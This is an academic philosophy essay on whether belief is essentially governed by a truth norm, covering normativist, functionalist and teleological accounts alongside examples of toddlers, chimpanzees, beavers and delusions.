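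Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reject the second step. They think that belief's causal role, meaning what causes beliefs and what beliefs cause, already distinguishes it from other acceptances. A child who believed that a chair was a pail of water would expect to find something wet in it, but a child who only imagines this does not. Imaginings are mostly isolated from the rest of what a person thinks, so someone who would love to fly and imagines that she is an eagle does not jump off a cliff.

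Glüer and Wikforss are not satisfied with Velleman's appeal to beliefs that counteract imaginings. They think it is no accident that these beliefs are present. It seems that the child has to believe the chair isn't a pail in order to imagine that it is one, but she normally can't believe it is a pail while knowing that it isn't. Children also don't have to learn to keep imagining and believing apart, since they seem to know that they are pretending as soon as they begin to pretend, at about fifteen months. The encyclopedia also lists Hamid Vahid among the philosophers who distinguish belief from other attitudes without holding that it essentially aims at truth.

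A normativist, someone who thinks that norms are part of what belief is, can answer that pretence is the wrong example, because some acceptances that are not beliefs guide action seriously. An engineer may assume that a bridge will carry twice its expected load and put in more steel, just as she might if she believed it. But the extra steel is presumably sensible because she believes that the load could be that heavy, or that the regulations require her to plan for it. Lo Presti (2014), in *Doxastic Normativity*, makes a similar point. Someone who wants a result and believes that there is only one way to get it has some reason to intend to do it that way, whereas someone who only supposes this has a reason to check.

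Normativists can also point out that some beliefs lack the causal role that philosophers describe, such as the belief of a mother who loves her son too much to doubt his innocence. Normativists can still count this as a belief, because a belief can violate the norm and still be subject to it. Glüer and Wikforss object that this lets too many states count as beliefs. They imagine a wildly irrational person whose states have no logical or evidential connection with one another and do not make sense of anything he does. If being subject to a norm were enough to make a state a belief, these could all be beliefs, just very bad ones. To avoid this result, normativists tend to add that beliefs by and large respond to evidence. Glüer and Wikforss reply that this addition distinguishes belief from other kinds of acceptance without the norm.

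A cautious essentialist might agree with Glüer and Wikforss only in part, because a feature can be essential without being needed for telling things apart. People can pick out water by its taste and boiling point, even though it is essentially H2O. Glüer and Wikforss have weakened the argument from individuation, but its conclusion could still be true.

The third step also has a problem. McHugh and Whiting ask us to suppose that, necessarily, pleasure and only pleasure ought to be promoted. It would not follow that what makes something a pleasure is that it ought to be promoted. A feeling might be a pleasure because of how it feels, and worth promoting for that reason. Similarly, even if beliefs are necessarily the only states that have to be true to be correct, this might be because of some other fact about what beliefs are.

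### Wedgwood's argument from rational dispositions

Wedgwood also argues from what believers are disposed to do. If someone formed and dropped an attitude only in the ways people form and drop hopes, that attitude would not be a belief. So having a belief requires certain dispositions. Wedgwood thinks the necessary ones are rational, because a perfectly rational being could have beliefs without any irrational dispositions, but nobody could have beliefs without any rational ones. We therefore have to mention rationality, which is normative, to say what belief is.

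Wedgwood argues that we can't avoid normative terms by listing the dispositions without calling them rational, because any such list needs a proviso that nothing defeats the reasoning. For example, a believer tends to think that a wall is red when it looks red, but it isn't rational to think so if one knows that a red lamp is shining on the wall, or that one has just taken a drug that affects colour vision. Wedgwood holds that the idea of a defeater is itself normative, because a defeater makes it no longer rational to draw the conclusion.

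This argument does not depend on whether anything else separates belief from imagining, so the objections to the argument from individuation do not apply to it. It is less clear that the proviso has to be normative. A psychologist might be able to describe how strongly people respond to lamps and drugs without deciding when they ought to respond. McHugh and Whiting raise this doubt, but add that even a complete non-normative description might show only that facts about rationality consist of non-normative facts, not that rationality is no part of the nature of belief.

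The argument also has to allow for how irrational people are. Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, answers that a disposition can be present but fail to show itself because something interferes. A glass is fragile even when good packing keeps it from breaking in a fall. Likewise, the mother may be disposed to follow the evidence even though her love for her son stops her from doing so. This seems right, since she would probably follow the evidence about somebody else's son.

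### Correctness, obligation, permission and value

It is harder than it looks to say exactly what the truth norm demands. Let Bp mean that someone believes that p, and let ↔ mean "if and only if". O means that something ought to be so, M that it may be so, and V that it has the kind of value that belongs to believing what is true. Philosophers have then proposed four main forms of the norm:

- Correctness: the belief that p is correct ↔ p
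- Obligation: O(Bp) ↔ p
- Permission: M(Bp) ↔ p
- Value: V(Bp) ↔ p

The obligation form has attracted the most criticism. It requires people to believe every truth, even those too complex for anyone to grasp. It also fails to forbid false beliefs, as Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out in 2007. If p is false, the formula implies only that one is not obliged to believe p, so believing it may still be permissible. *Is the norm on belief evaluative* gives a version that adds a prohibition, so that one ought to believe p if it is true and ought not to if it is false, but this still requires people to believe every truth.

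One of Bykvist and Hattiangadi's examples is the proposition that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. This could easily be true. Suppose that rain has just begun to fall on an island where everyone is asleep, and that nobody elsewhere has any view about the island's weather. According to the obligation form, Ann, who lives there, ought to believe that it is raining there and nobody believes that it is. But if she believed this, she would believe that it was raining, which would make the proposition false. The obligation would disappear once she met it, and on the version with the prohibition she would then be obliged not to have the belief. Philosophers call such a proposition a blindspot. It can be true, and Ann can believe it, but it cannot be true while she believes it.

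Limiting the obligation to questions people are considering would spare them from having to believe every truth about blades of grass. But it would not solve the blindspot problem, because Ann might wake up and wonder whether it is raining when nobody believes that it is.

Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, blames the word "ought" for these difficulties and proposes the permission form, which Shah and Velleman also accept. In symbols, its ban on false beliefs is ¬p → ¬M(Bp), which is equivalent to ¬p → O(¬Bp). Under this form, while everyone is asleep, Ann may believe the blindspot, but she loses that permission as soon as she believes it. A permission that nobody can use is strange, but it doesn't put Ann in the wrong whatever she does, as an obligation that nobody can fulfil would.

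The correctness form avoids even this oddity if it applies only to beliefs that people actually have. While the blindspot is true, nobody believes it, so there is no belief to assess. If Ann comes to believe it, her belief is false and therefore incorrect. The trouble returns only if we read the formula as advice about what it would be correct for Ann to believe. We can likewise read the value form as an assessment of existing beliefs or as a recommendation about which beliefs to acquire, and only the second reading would lead Ann to a false belief.

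Wedgwood prefers to state the norm in terms of correctness, and the blindspot gives him good reason to. His essay *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013) also answers Bykvist and Hattiangadi by examining how normative concepts apply to belief, and extends the norm to partial belief. The extension matters because someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain does not have a belief that is simply true or false. The correctness version is safer from the blindspot objection because it requires less of people, but that also makes it easier to suspect that "correct" just means "true".

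### Norms that apply to belief without making it what it is

Gideon Rosen accepts that norms apply to beliefs but doubts that this tells us what beliefs are. McHugh and Whiting quote his suggestion that facts about belief might be built "entirely from non-normative materials" and only then fall under norms. Speed limits, for example, apply to cars, but we can say everything about what a car is without mentioning them. Speed limits vary between countries, whereas the truth norm may apply wherever there are beliefs. Still, even a norm that necessarily applies to all beliefs need not be part of what makes them beliefs, as the example of pleasure shows.

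This also defeats a quick argument for essentialism. If someone believes that it is raining, and it is raining, then she believes it correctly. That conclusion looks normative, and the fact that it is raining is not, so it may seem that the normative element must come from her having a belief. But it could come from a separate principle that true beliefs are correct. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, note that one can accept such a principle without claiming that it is constitutive of belief. They add that the principle could not then explain where the norms of belief come from, since it would be one of them.

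Papineau goes further and denies that belief has any norms of its own. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs. Doctors ought to find out which treatments work, for example, but that is a moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully, and nobody supposes that driving has a special kind of normativity. The reason can also be personal, as when Papineau wants to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing so that he can watch them. Where nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on the truth, he thinks there is nothing wrong with a false belief. He imagines John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well and is sure that he is healthy. A simple test would tell him the truth and make him miserable. Papineau thinks John does nothing wrong by keeping his false belief and not taking the test.

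Most of us would still call John's belief incorrect, and unjustified too if the disease runs in his family. Papineau replies with his own chess example. Suppose moving your queen is your best move, but you don't care about winning and your opponent would be terribly upset to lose. It doesn't follow that you ought to move your queen. Chess players call the move the best because they take for granted that winning is worthwhile. Similarly, he says, when we call a belief unjustified, we take for granted that avoiding error is worthwhile, which is usually true but not in John's case.

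The essentialist can agree with nearly all of this. The correctness form sets a standard for John's belief, not for his decision about whether to take a test. He can have every reason to stay at home and still be wrong about his health. Papineau asks how serious a mistake of this kind would have to be to outweigh John's peace of mind, and finds the question absurd. This is a fair objection to the view that the truth norm gives John a reason to see a doctor, but not to the view that it only sets a standard for his belief. Papineau would say that such a standard is not a norm, because it need not give anybody a reason to do anything. The dispute is then largely about how much a standard has to require of people to count as normative.

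Papineau also poses a dilemma for essentialists. If they mean that the truth norm applies to all believers, he says, they are just asserting what he denies, unless they explain why the norm is part of the nature of belief. If they mean that all believers are guided by the norm, they are describing what believers do, which doesn't show that anyone ought to do it. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states track the truth, come from perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but who have no general commitment to truth. He thinks they do nothing wrong by being mistaken when nothing valuable depends on whether they are right.

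In his argument about rational dispositions, Wedgwood has at least tried to give the explanation Papineau asks for. He also does not have to accept that schmelievers lack beliefs. If their states respond to evidence in the right way, he can say that they are believers who have never noticed the norm that applies to them.

Essentialism has an awkward consequence that Rosen's view avoids. Error theorists think that nothing is really right or wrong, or correct or incorrect. If both they and essentialism were right, there would be no beliefs, because nothing would be subject to the norm that makes a state a belief. McHugh and Whiting explain that some essentialists use this as an argument against error theory, since an error theorist could not then believe her own theory. Bart Streumer, who defends error theory, replies that she could have "quasi-beliefs", which are like beliefs but not normative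 by nature. It still seems strange that a dispute about whether norms exist should settle whether a toddler believes that her rabbit is under the cushion. On Rosen's view it would not, because the toddler would have the same belief whether or not any norm applied to it.

A similar worry concerns causation. The toddler lifts the cushion because of what she believes. If her state is a belief partly because it is subject to a norm, and norms do not cause anything, it is hard to see how its being a belief could help explain what she does. Some essentialists answer that normative properties depend on other properties that do have effects, such as her state's tendency to change when she sees what is under the cushion. But then that tendency alone seems to explain what she does.

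### What essentialism implies about toddlers and chimpanzees

If essentialism is right, the truth norm applies to the toddler as long as she has a belief, even if she lacks the concept of belief. On Shah and Velleman's account, her father applied the norm when he called her state a belief, whereas on Wedgwood's account he noticed that the norm already applied. A chimpanzee that expects a banana in the empty box likewise has an incorrect belief, whether or not a keeper is watching.

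This is easiest to accept in the correctness form. It would be odd to say that a toddler ought to believe that the rabbit is behind the sofa when she has had no chance to find out, and odder to say it of a chimpanzee. But we can call their beliefs incorrect without blaming them. It is a further question whether a standard they cannot understand is really a norm for them, or only one that others can use.

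Essentialism leaves open whether toddlers and chimpanzees have beliefs. Wedgwood holds that to have beliefs, a thinker must be disposed to conform to some basic requirements of rationality, for example by making certain simple inferences or by judging that things are as they look. The thinker need not know that these are requirements. A toddler who finds nothing under the cushion and looks elsewhere seems to meet this condition, and so does a chimpanzee that changes its choice when it discovers that a stone could have made the rattle. The experiments on chimpanzees therefore support the claim that the truth norm applies to them, even if they never think about their beliefs.

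An essentialist who relied only on the argument from individuation could not use this evidence. According to that argument, only the norm distinguishes belief from other acceptances, so an animal whose state was not subject to the norm could behave in exactly the same way. We could not learn from watching the chimpanzee search whether it believed that the banana was in the box or accepted this in some other way. If its response to evidence does help us tell which it is, then belief differs from other acceptances in more than the norm, as Glüer and Wikforss say.

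## Aims and functions that make belief truth-directed

A chimpanzee never adopted the truth norm, so if its beliefs are correct only when they are true, something else must explain why. Some philosophers look for the explanation in aims and functions, which something can have without being able to think about norms. A hunting dog has aims, for example, and a heart has a function. Velleman defended an account of this kind in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), before he and Shah wrote together.

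On Velleman's account, the aim of accepting only truths can belong either to a person or to a system within her. Small children's beliefs require the second version because, as Glüer and Wikforss point out, someone who has an aim for one of her own acceptances must be able to think about that acceptance, and small children arguably cannot. On that version, a child's acceptance is a belief if the mechanisms that regulate it have the function of tracking the truth, whatever the child intends.

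Velleman explains biased beliefs in the same way. A mother who cannot doubt her son's innocence and a man who daydreams about being a sea captain both ignore the evidence. Velleman would say that the daydream has no tendency to follow the truth, whereas the mother's belief has such a tendency, which her love has diverted. Her belief-forming mechanisms still have the function of tracking the truth, but her love keeps them from performing it.

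McHugh notes that this kind of regulation can be automatic and still be something the person does, rather than something a subpersonal part of her does. When the toddler finds no rabbit under the cushion, it is natural to say that she changes her mind, even though she did not set out to have a true belief.

### When the aim belongs to the believer

Steglich-Petersen gives the person's own aim a larger role. In "No Norm Needed" (2006), he compares believing to concealing. To conceal a letter is partly to aim that someone will not find it, so a person who accidentally drops it behind a desk has not concealed it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he likewise holds that believing something is accepting it with the purpose of getting its truth value right. The juror does this when she makes up her mind about the alibi.

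He agrees that people form many beliefs without any such purpose. He counts these states as beliefs because they are "to some degree conducive to the hypothetical aim" of someone who did intend to form a belief in the full sense. If an adult who wanted to know where the rabbit was could borrow the toddler's state of mind, it would serve her fairly well, because it came from looking and would change with further looking. The toddler's state is therefore a belief in a secondary sense.

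Without some further limit, this makes too many things beliefs. A tree's rings serve the aim of anyone who wants to know its age, but they are not beliefs. Steglich-Petersen discusses only cognitive states and processes, which excludes tree rings, but then the account depends heavily on what makes a state cognitive. It is also odd for a child's state to count as a belief because of what it could do for someone with an aim she lacks. In *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, Steglich-Petersen looks back on the 2006 paper and writes that mechanisms below the level of intention can also realise the aim, provided that they share certain features with intentions. On this reading, his view is close to Velleman's, and the toddler's beliefs can themselves have the aim.

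Even adults often form beliefs that serve no aim of theirs. Someone who has recorded a football match and hopes not to hear the score before watching it might overhear a neighbour shouting that her team lost. She then has excellent reason to believe it and cannot help doing so. Thomas Kelly argued against explaining rational belief by people's aims, because people are indifferent to some truths and wish to avoid others. Owens points to another difference between believing and pursuing an aim. A quiz contestant decides when to stop thinking and guess, but nobody decides in this way when to start believing. Shah and Velleman reply that guessing is an act and belief is a state, so we should expect people to control them differently.

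Appealing to functions avoids these difficulties. A kidney filters blood whether or not its owner wants it to, and a cognitive system could likewise have the function of producing true beliefs in someone who would rather not have them.

### What a belief-forming system is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explained how a mechanism can have a purpose that nobody gave it. In "Biosemantics" (1989), she describes how beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger, which makes other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them if there really is danger, and otherwise interrupts what they are doing for nothing. The same reasoning applies to states inside a single animal:

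1. Some ancestral beavers had mechanisms that turned sights and sounds into inner states, and these states varied with whether a predator was near.
2. Other mechanisms in the same animals used these states to control when they hid.
3. Hiding saved a beaver's life when the state matched the facts, and wasted its time when there was no predator.
4. Beavers with these mechanisms therefore left more offspring, which inherited the mechanisms.
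5. So beavers have the mechanisms today because, in the past, they produced states that matched the facts. Producing such states is their proper function.

A mechanism can have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is what sperm are for, because there would be no sperm today if none had done it. A beaver's mechanisms can have the function of representing predators even if most of its alarms are false. When the beaver mistakes a log on the bank for a wolf, its mechanisms may be intact, but they have not performed their function. They can have this function, and fail to perform it, without the beaver thinking about its own states.

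Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, contrasts beliefs with the information in a plant's roots, which grow towards minerals in the soil. The plant can use this information only to grow in that direction. Humans, other higher primates, and some other mammals and birds can combine what they perceive and remember with what they want, and so work out what to do. Bird argues that they could not do this unless their senses and memory delivered information in a common form. He calls the systems that deliver it cognitive systems, and the information they deliver consists of beliefs. A beaver that simply dives whenever it hears a certain noise might not have beliefs at all, but one that remembered which bank the noise came from, and later fed on the other bank, would be closer to having a belief.

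If functions come from natural selection, undesigned creatures are a problem, as Rosen's example showed. Glüer and Wikforss raise the same problem with Davidson's swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On Velleman's account, swampman would have no beliefs, though it behaves just as the man would. We would have none either if our cognitive systems turned out to have a purpose other than truth. Velleman thought this extremely unlikely, because a belief becomes unsettled as soon as we notice a gap between it and the truth. Glüer and Wikforss answer that introspection shows how beliefs behave, but not what their mechanisms are for, which might have been practical success.

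Bird suggests that anyone who thinks the swampman could have knowledge should define a system's functions by what it contributes to survival and reproduction now, not by what it did in the past. In *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the link between belief and truth depends on some believers' biological histories, and denies that it holds for every possible believer. The swampman could then have beliefs without that link. Glüer and Wikforss would define belief by what it actually does in reasoning and action, without appealing to such functions. This is the simplest way to allow that the swampman has beliefs, but it makes it harder to explain why a false belief that plays its usual role has failed.

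### Whether the aim is truth or knowledge

Bird thinks that cognitive systems have the function of producing true beliefs, but that belief aims at knowledge, because a system can produce the right result without working properly. He imagines Elsa, an electrician whose heart stops. She falls on to live cables, and the shock makes her heart pump blood. Her heart performs its function, but it is malfunctioning, because the stimulus should come from its natural pacemaker.

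Bird thinks true beliefs can come about in the wrong way too. Suppose the juror looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and comes to believe, correctly, that it is four o'clock. Her eyes work properly, but Bird also requires a suitable environment, and a stopped clock does not provide one. Her belief is therefore true without being knowledge. In his view, a belief meets all the standards that apply to it only if it is knowledge.

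A norm of knowledge would distinguish beliefs from guesses, which nobody expects to be knowledge. Bird also gives the example of Stanley, who has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. After the draw, but before hearing the result, Stanley believes that his ticket has lost. His belief is true, but Bird thinks he should not hold it outright, since he might then throw the ticket away. If a ticket costs €0.50 and the prize is €1,000,000, each ticket is worth €1 on average before the draw, so it is reasonable to buy one. But someone who kept buying tickets and throwing them away would be certain to lose money. Bird argues that a norm of knowledge, unlike a norm of truth, explains what is wrong with Stanley's belief.

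These cases show that a true belief can be defective, but they do not clearly show that it can be incorrect. Elsa's blood is moving as it should even though her heart is malfunctioning, and the juror was right about the time even though she was lucky. Wedgwood's distinction between correct and rational belief supports a similar answer about Stanley, who can be right about his ticket without having enough reason to be sure. Even choosing knowledge over truth would not exclude animals. On Bird's account, a chimpanzee that sees where the banana goes can know where it is, as long as its eyes and memory are working, even if it cannot think about what it knows.

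### False alarms

Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so the function of belief-forming systems may be to produce useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. False alarms about predators are the usual example.

Suppose that hiding from a predator that is not there costs a beaver 1 unit, in lost feeding time, while failing to hide from one that is there costs it 100. Count the cost of a right choice as zero. If p is the probability that a predator is near, hiding costs 1 − p on average and staying put costs 100p. Hiding is therefore better when

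1 − p < 100p, which means p > 1/101,

or slightly less than 1 per cent. Now take a kind of rustle that comes from a predator one time in twenty. Over a thousand such rustles, beavers that always hid would do so 950 times for nothing, at a cost of 950, while beavers that never hid would pay 5,000 for the fifty predators.

A beaver can hide whenever it hears the rustle without believing that there is a predator. It could accurately put the risk at 5 per cent and hide anyway, just as people fasten their seat belts without believing they will crash. The 1/101 figure is a threshold for acting. A beaver that hid because it falsely believed a predator was near would do no better than one that hid just in case.

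A beaver convinced of the danger would do worse if the same belief affected another decision. Suppose a beaver loses 30 units by moving to a new pond when there is no predator, and 100 by staying when there is one. Moving is better only if p is greater than 30/130, or about 23 per cent. A beaver that puts the risk at 5 per cent will hide for a while but keep its pond. One that is convinced of the danger will move, and will lose an average of 28.5 instead of 5.

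Bird gives a related reason to think that the function of cognitive systems is truth. Belief is useful because it separates information from any particular response, so an animal can combine that information with other information in new situations. A bias that suits one response may not suit others. He suggests that a biased system may have kept its bias from an older system that connected a stimulus directly to a response. He treats heuristics, which trade some accuracy for speed or economy, differently from biases. A heart twice as big might pump blood better but require too much food. We still say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to do so as well as its food supply allows.

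Bird adds that an animal never benefits from falsely believing that a predator is present. This seems true of any single occasion, but selection also acts on dispositions. If a simple animal could only be in a "predator" state or a "no predator" state, and hid only in the first, selection would favour a mechanism that put it in the "predator" state at every suspicious rustle. But since this state only makes the animal hide, we could equally take it to mean that there might be a predator, which would be true. So the case for a function of believing falsely is weakest for animals that can do the least with their states.

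### Beliefs that help by being false

In "The Evolution of Misbelief" (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection might have favoured for their own sake. They set aside those that come from a breakdown or from the ordinary limits of a system that lacks information, and those that help by luck. They also set aside cases like the beaver's, where a cautious policy explains the benefit without any false belief. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions remained, in which people think too well of themselves, their prospects or their control over events. Someone who overrates her chances of recovering from an illness may take better care of herself because of that false belief.

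Bird considers Sullivan-Bissett's related argument that some belief-forming mechanisms have functions besides producing true beliefs, because self-deception can help a person function effectively. He replies that such functions are secondary, just as the heart's main function is to pump blood even though it also releases a hormone that acts on the kidneys when blood pressure suddenly rises.

This reply is plausible for a person's cognitive system as a whole, but the patient's positive illusion might come from a mechanism that evolved specifically to produce such illusions. If a belief's standard comes from the mechanism that produced it, her false belief meets that standard. To call it incorrect, Bird has to take the standard from the wider system that uses her beliefs as information. There is some reason to do this, because she will rely on the same belief when she decides whether to make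 a will, and it will mislead her.

### How much a belief must respond to evidence

Even if we know what a system is for, we may not know how well one of its states must respond to evidence to be a belief. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton proposes a minimum. A state is a belief only if its owner's psychology allows her to revise it rationally in response to any sufficiently strong evidence against it that is available to her. A change that evidence causes by accident does not count as rational revision. Helton imagines someone who reads that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, falls off her chair in shock, bangs her head, and as a result loses her belief that extraterrestrials do not exist. Revision need not be deliberate, and the believer need not notice it, so toddlers and chimpanzees can meet the condition.

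Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner is capable of revising it. If strong evidence conflicts with a belief, the believer has some obligation to revise it, though other evidence may outweigh this obligation. People have such obligations only if they are capable of meeting them. For example, someone who cannot read Mandarin has no rational obligation to notice that a Mandarin text contradicts its English translation.

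The condition is weaker than it sounds, because someone can have a capacity without showing it, just as a well-packed glass is still fragile. Helton cites a study by Schwind and colleagues of people's views on using medicine to improve mental, artistic or athletic abilities. Participants who could choose one of eight arguments to read tended to choose one that agreed with them, and their views hardly changed. Their views became more moderate when the researchers encouraged them to read an argument on the other side, so they had been able to revise their views all along.

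Delusions are harder to classify. Helton imagines a woman who has good reason to believe that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view, though the rest of her mind works normally. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends tell her, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton concludes that her view is no longer a belief and may be a "non-doxastic delusion". Velleman similarly claimed that a man who thinks he is Napoleon has a fantasy, not a belief, about who he is.

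It is more natural to say that the woman has a belief she cannot get rid of. She acts on it, reasons from it and sincerely tells people that the market is on Fridays. Helton answers that none of these is enough for belief. Pretence can guide action, a geometry student can reason from something she supposes, and people can sincerely misreport what they believe. But the woman is neither pretending nor supposing, and she does all three things together. On a functional account, a diseased heart is still a heart, and her view can likewise be a belief even though it comes from a damaged system.

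The comparison with the heart also casts doubt on Helton's argument. A failing heart ought to pump blood even if it no longer can. If the woman's belief ought to change in that sense, it does not follow that she can change it, though blaming her for keeping it would be unfair. Helton could reply that revising the belief would merely be better and that the woman has no rational obligation to do so. That may be right about what we can ask of the woman, but it does not show that her state is no longer a belief.

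However, having the right function cannot be enough. Glüer and Wikforss also raise their objection about the wildly irrational person against functions, since his mechanisms might have the right function but be malfunctioning. It may be better to consider the whole system rather than each state separately. If most of the states a system produces respond to evidence and guide action, an occasional state that stays fixed whatever the evidence can still be a belief. The woman has many working beliefs about days, streets and shopping bags, and she could not act on her fixed belief without them. Someone whose convictions were all fixed would be much less clearly a believer.

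### From function to correctness

Even if belief-forming systems respond to evidence, it may not follow that false beliefs are incorrect. Shah and Velleman accept Shah's objection that how a state is regulated does not determine how it ought to turn out. For example, shadows shorten as the sun rises, but a shadow that failed to shorten would be puzzling, not incorrect.

A functionalist can agree about shadows, because nothing selected them for following the sun. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, so a function is more than a pattern in what the thing does. Bird gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to produce melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep. A gland that produces none is not doing what it ought to do, however regularly it fails. Similarly, a system whose function is to produce true beliefs fails when it produces a false one, even if nothing in its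 workings would ever correct the mistake.

Shah could reply that this is the wrong kind of "ought". Learning that evolution gave them a taste for sugar does not give people a reason to eat more of it, and the juror is not trying to fulfil a biological function when she considers the alibi. Nor does the function explain why she must set aside her wish to acquit, which was the point of the teleologist's dilemma. Bird claims only that functions set a standard of correctness, and denies that they directly determine what anyone should believe. He acknowledges that McHugh and Benjamin Kiesewetter have argued that an account like his cannot explain the demands of rationality.

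A chimpanzee's beliefs may need only a standard of correctness to be truth-directed. If a chimpanzee expects a banana in an empty box, then on Bird's account the expectation is incorrect because the chimpanzee's cognitive system has failed to do what it is for, and it would be incorrect even if no creature had the concept of belief. On Shah and Velleman's expressivist account, calling the expectation incorrect means applying a norm to it.

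## Whether a norm can apply to a believer who cannot grasp it

If Bird is right, a chimpanzee can have an incorrect belief even though it has no idea that beliefs can be correct or incorrect. One might object that a norm has to be something its subjects can follow, and that nobody can follow a norm about beliefs without being able to think about beliefs. The objection amounts to this argument:

1. A norm applies to someone's state only if it can guide her in having that state.
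2. A norm guides someone only if she represents her state as falling under it.
3. Nobody can represent a state as falling under the truth norm without the concept of belief.
4. So the truth norm applies only to the beliefs of those who have the concept of belief.

Unlike Davidson's argument, this one is compatible with toddlers and chimpanzees having beliefs. It implies only that their false beliefs are not incorrect. Shah and Velleman do not accept that conclusion, since they let a father apply the truth norm to his toddler's belief. But they think the norm guides only people who have the concept of belief. If they also held that a norm applies only to believers it can guide, they would have to say the father was mistaken to apply it.

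The claim that applying the truth norm to one's own state requires the concept of belief is hard to fault, because the norm is about beliefs. A toddler who thinks "no rabbit here" is thinking about a rabbit and a cushion, not about a belief. The two claims about guidance are more doubtful.

### What someone ought to do and how a thing ought to be

The idea that a norm must be able to guide those it applies to comes from rules for action. A rule to close the gate when leaving a field applies only to those who can tell that they are leaving and can close the gate, so sheep that wander out have not broken it. But people can break a rule without noticing that it applies. A driver who misses a speed limit sign is still speeding, because she could have read it. A toddler will be able to think about her beliefs in a few years, so if a distant ability were enough, the truth norm would already apply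 to her. Anyone who wants to exclude her must require that the norm can guide a believer now, or could if the believer paid more attention.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished an "ought-to-do", which requires an action of someone who can recognise the circumstances that call for it, from an "ought-to-be", which sets a standard for a thing's condition. His example of an ought-to-be was that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, though a clock cannot understand this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* mention a similar distinction in German philosophy, which has a separate term for an "ought" that concerns doing.

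A failing heart is likewise not as it ought to be, although it cannot follow a rule and its owner may be too young to know she has a heart. Similarly, we might say that the toddler's belief that her rabbit is under the cushion is not as a belief ought to be, without saying that she ought to have done anything differently. Giromini (2023), in *Deberes de ser*, observes that philosophers discuss Sellars's ought-to-bes mostly in connection with the rules of language. But O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, also applies them to perception, which produces most of a toddler's beliefs.

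An ought-to-be of this kind may not be a norm at all. McHugh and Whiting report the view that calling true beliefs correct prescribes nothing and only sorts beliefs into two groups. A grocer sorts apples by size, but a small apple has not failed at anything. Lo Presti similarly writes that someone who believes something untrue has a false belief, "and that's about it". The comparison with the heart gives a partial answer, because Bird can say that a false belief, unlike a small apple, comes from a system that has failed to do what it is for.

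Sellars held instead that if something ought to be a certain way, then, other things being equal and where possible, somebody ought to make it so. If a clock's chimes are late, its owner ought to have it repaired. If a toddler is wrong about where things are, perhaps her parents ought to show her. On this view, the standard for her belief is a norm in the full sense, but adults are the ones who follow it. The view fits toddlers better than wild animals, because nobody has a duty to correct a wild chimpanzee's beliefs about fruit. Saying that somebody would have this duty if it were possible to carry it out seems to add nothing to saying that the chimpanzee's belief is incorrect.

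Conceptualists want the truth norm to explain why the juror considers only where the defendant was. An ought-to-be that she could not represent would not explain this, but it does not follow that the standard fails to apply to the toddler's belief. A conceptualist could insist that standards which cannot guide anyone are not norms. The first premise would then be true by definition, and the conclusion would be only that the toddler is under no instruction about what to believe, which an essentialist can accept.

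Lo Presti has another objection to norms that nobody follows. He argues that if a state is a belief because a norm applies to it, then what kind of state it is is settled before its owner considers how to regard the proposition. The "ought" comes "too early" for her to follow it, so he calls it empty. This would be a serious problem for an ought-to-do, but not for an ought-to-be for beliefs, because a belief can meet or fall short of a standard without anyone acting on it.

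### Following a rule without thinking about it

Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, shows that following a rule takes more than conforming to it. People who walk down a corridor put one foot in front of the other, as a rule might require, but they are not following any such rule. A natural suggestion is that following a rule also takes a thought about the rule. That would support the second premise, that a norm guides someone only if she represents her state as falling under it.

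Glüer and Wikforss argue that this suggestion leads to an infinite regress if every belief has to be guided by a rule. Let R be a rule for forming beliefs, such as the truth norm. As Swindlehurst explains their argument, someone who follows R in coming to believe that p must reason, perhaps unconsciously, in something like this way:

- I want to believe what accords with R.
- Believing that p accords with R.
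- So I want to believe that p.

The middle step expresses the belief that believing that p accords with R. If R must guide that belief too, she needs a further belief that holding it also accords with R. R must then guide the further belief, which requires another, and so on. She could therefore never form the belief that p.

Conceptualists can escape this version of the regress because they do not think that a norm guides every belief. They can say that no norm guides the juror's belief about what accords with R. The philosopher Paul Boghossian has a version that is harder to escape, because it concerns rules of every kind. Suppose someone follows the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. She sees that an email needs an answer and infers that she should answer it now. But inferring also seems to be a form of rule-following, where the rule is roughly that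 if one is to do X in circumstances C, and C obtains, one is to do X. If following that rule took a further inference, she would have to follow the rule again to make that inference, and so on without end, so she could never answer the email.

So it must be possible to follow some rules without first working out how they apply. Sellars discussed a similar problem about language. Nobody could learn a first language by reading its rules, the way people can learn canasta, because they would already need a language to read them.

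Swindlehurst's solution draws on Wittgenstein, who wrote that he followed rules "blindly". Someone who has learned to go by signposts turns the way a signpost points, and needs no second rule about how to read it. Swindlehurst thinks this person still accepts a rule, and that the rule is part of what her state of mind represents, but that training has connected this state directly to what she does. Glüer and Wikforss are unconvinced by appeals to practice because they think a practice is just a regularity in what people do, like walking down corridors.

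If Swindlehurst is right, the second premise is not clearly false, because he still requires the follower to represent the rule. But he compares accepting a rule to a native speaker's grasp of grammar. A three-year-old who says "I runned" seems to be following a rule about verbs, though she presumably has no concept of a verb, so perhaps she could likewise follow the truth norm without the concept of belief. It is hard to say, though, how this would differ from merely being regulated for truth. "Runned" is good evidence of a rule because the child is unlikely to have copied it from an adult. Looking behind the sofa is not similar evidence that she has accepted a norm, because she would do the same if she were just responding to what she saw.

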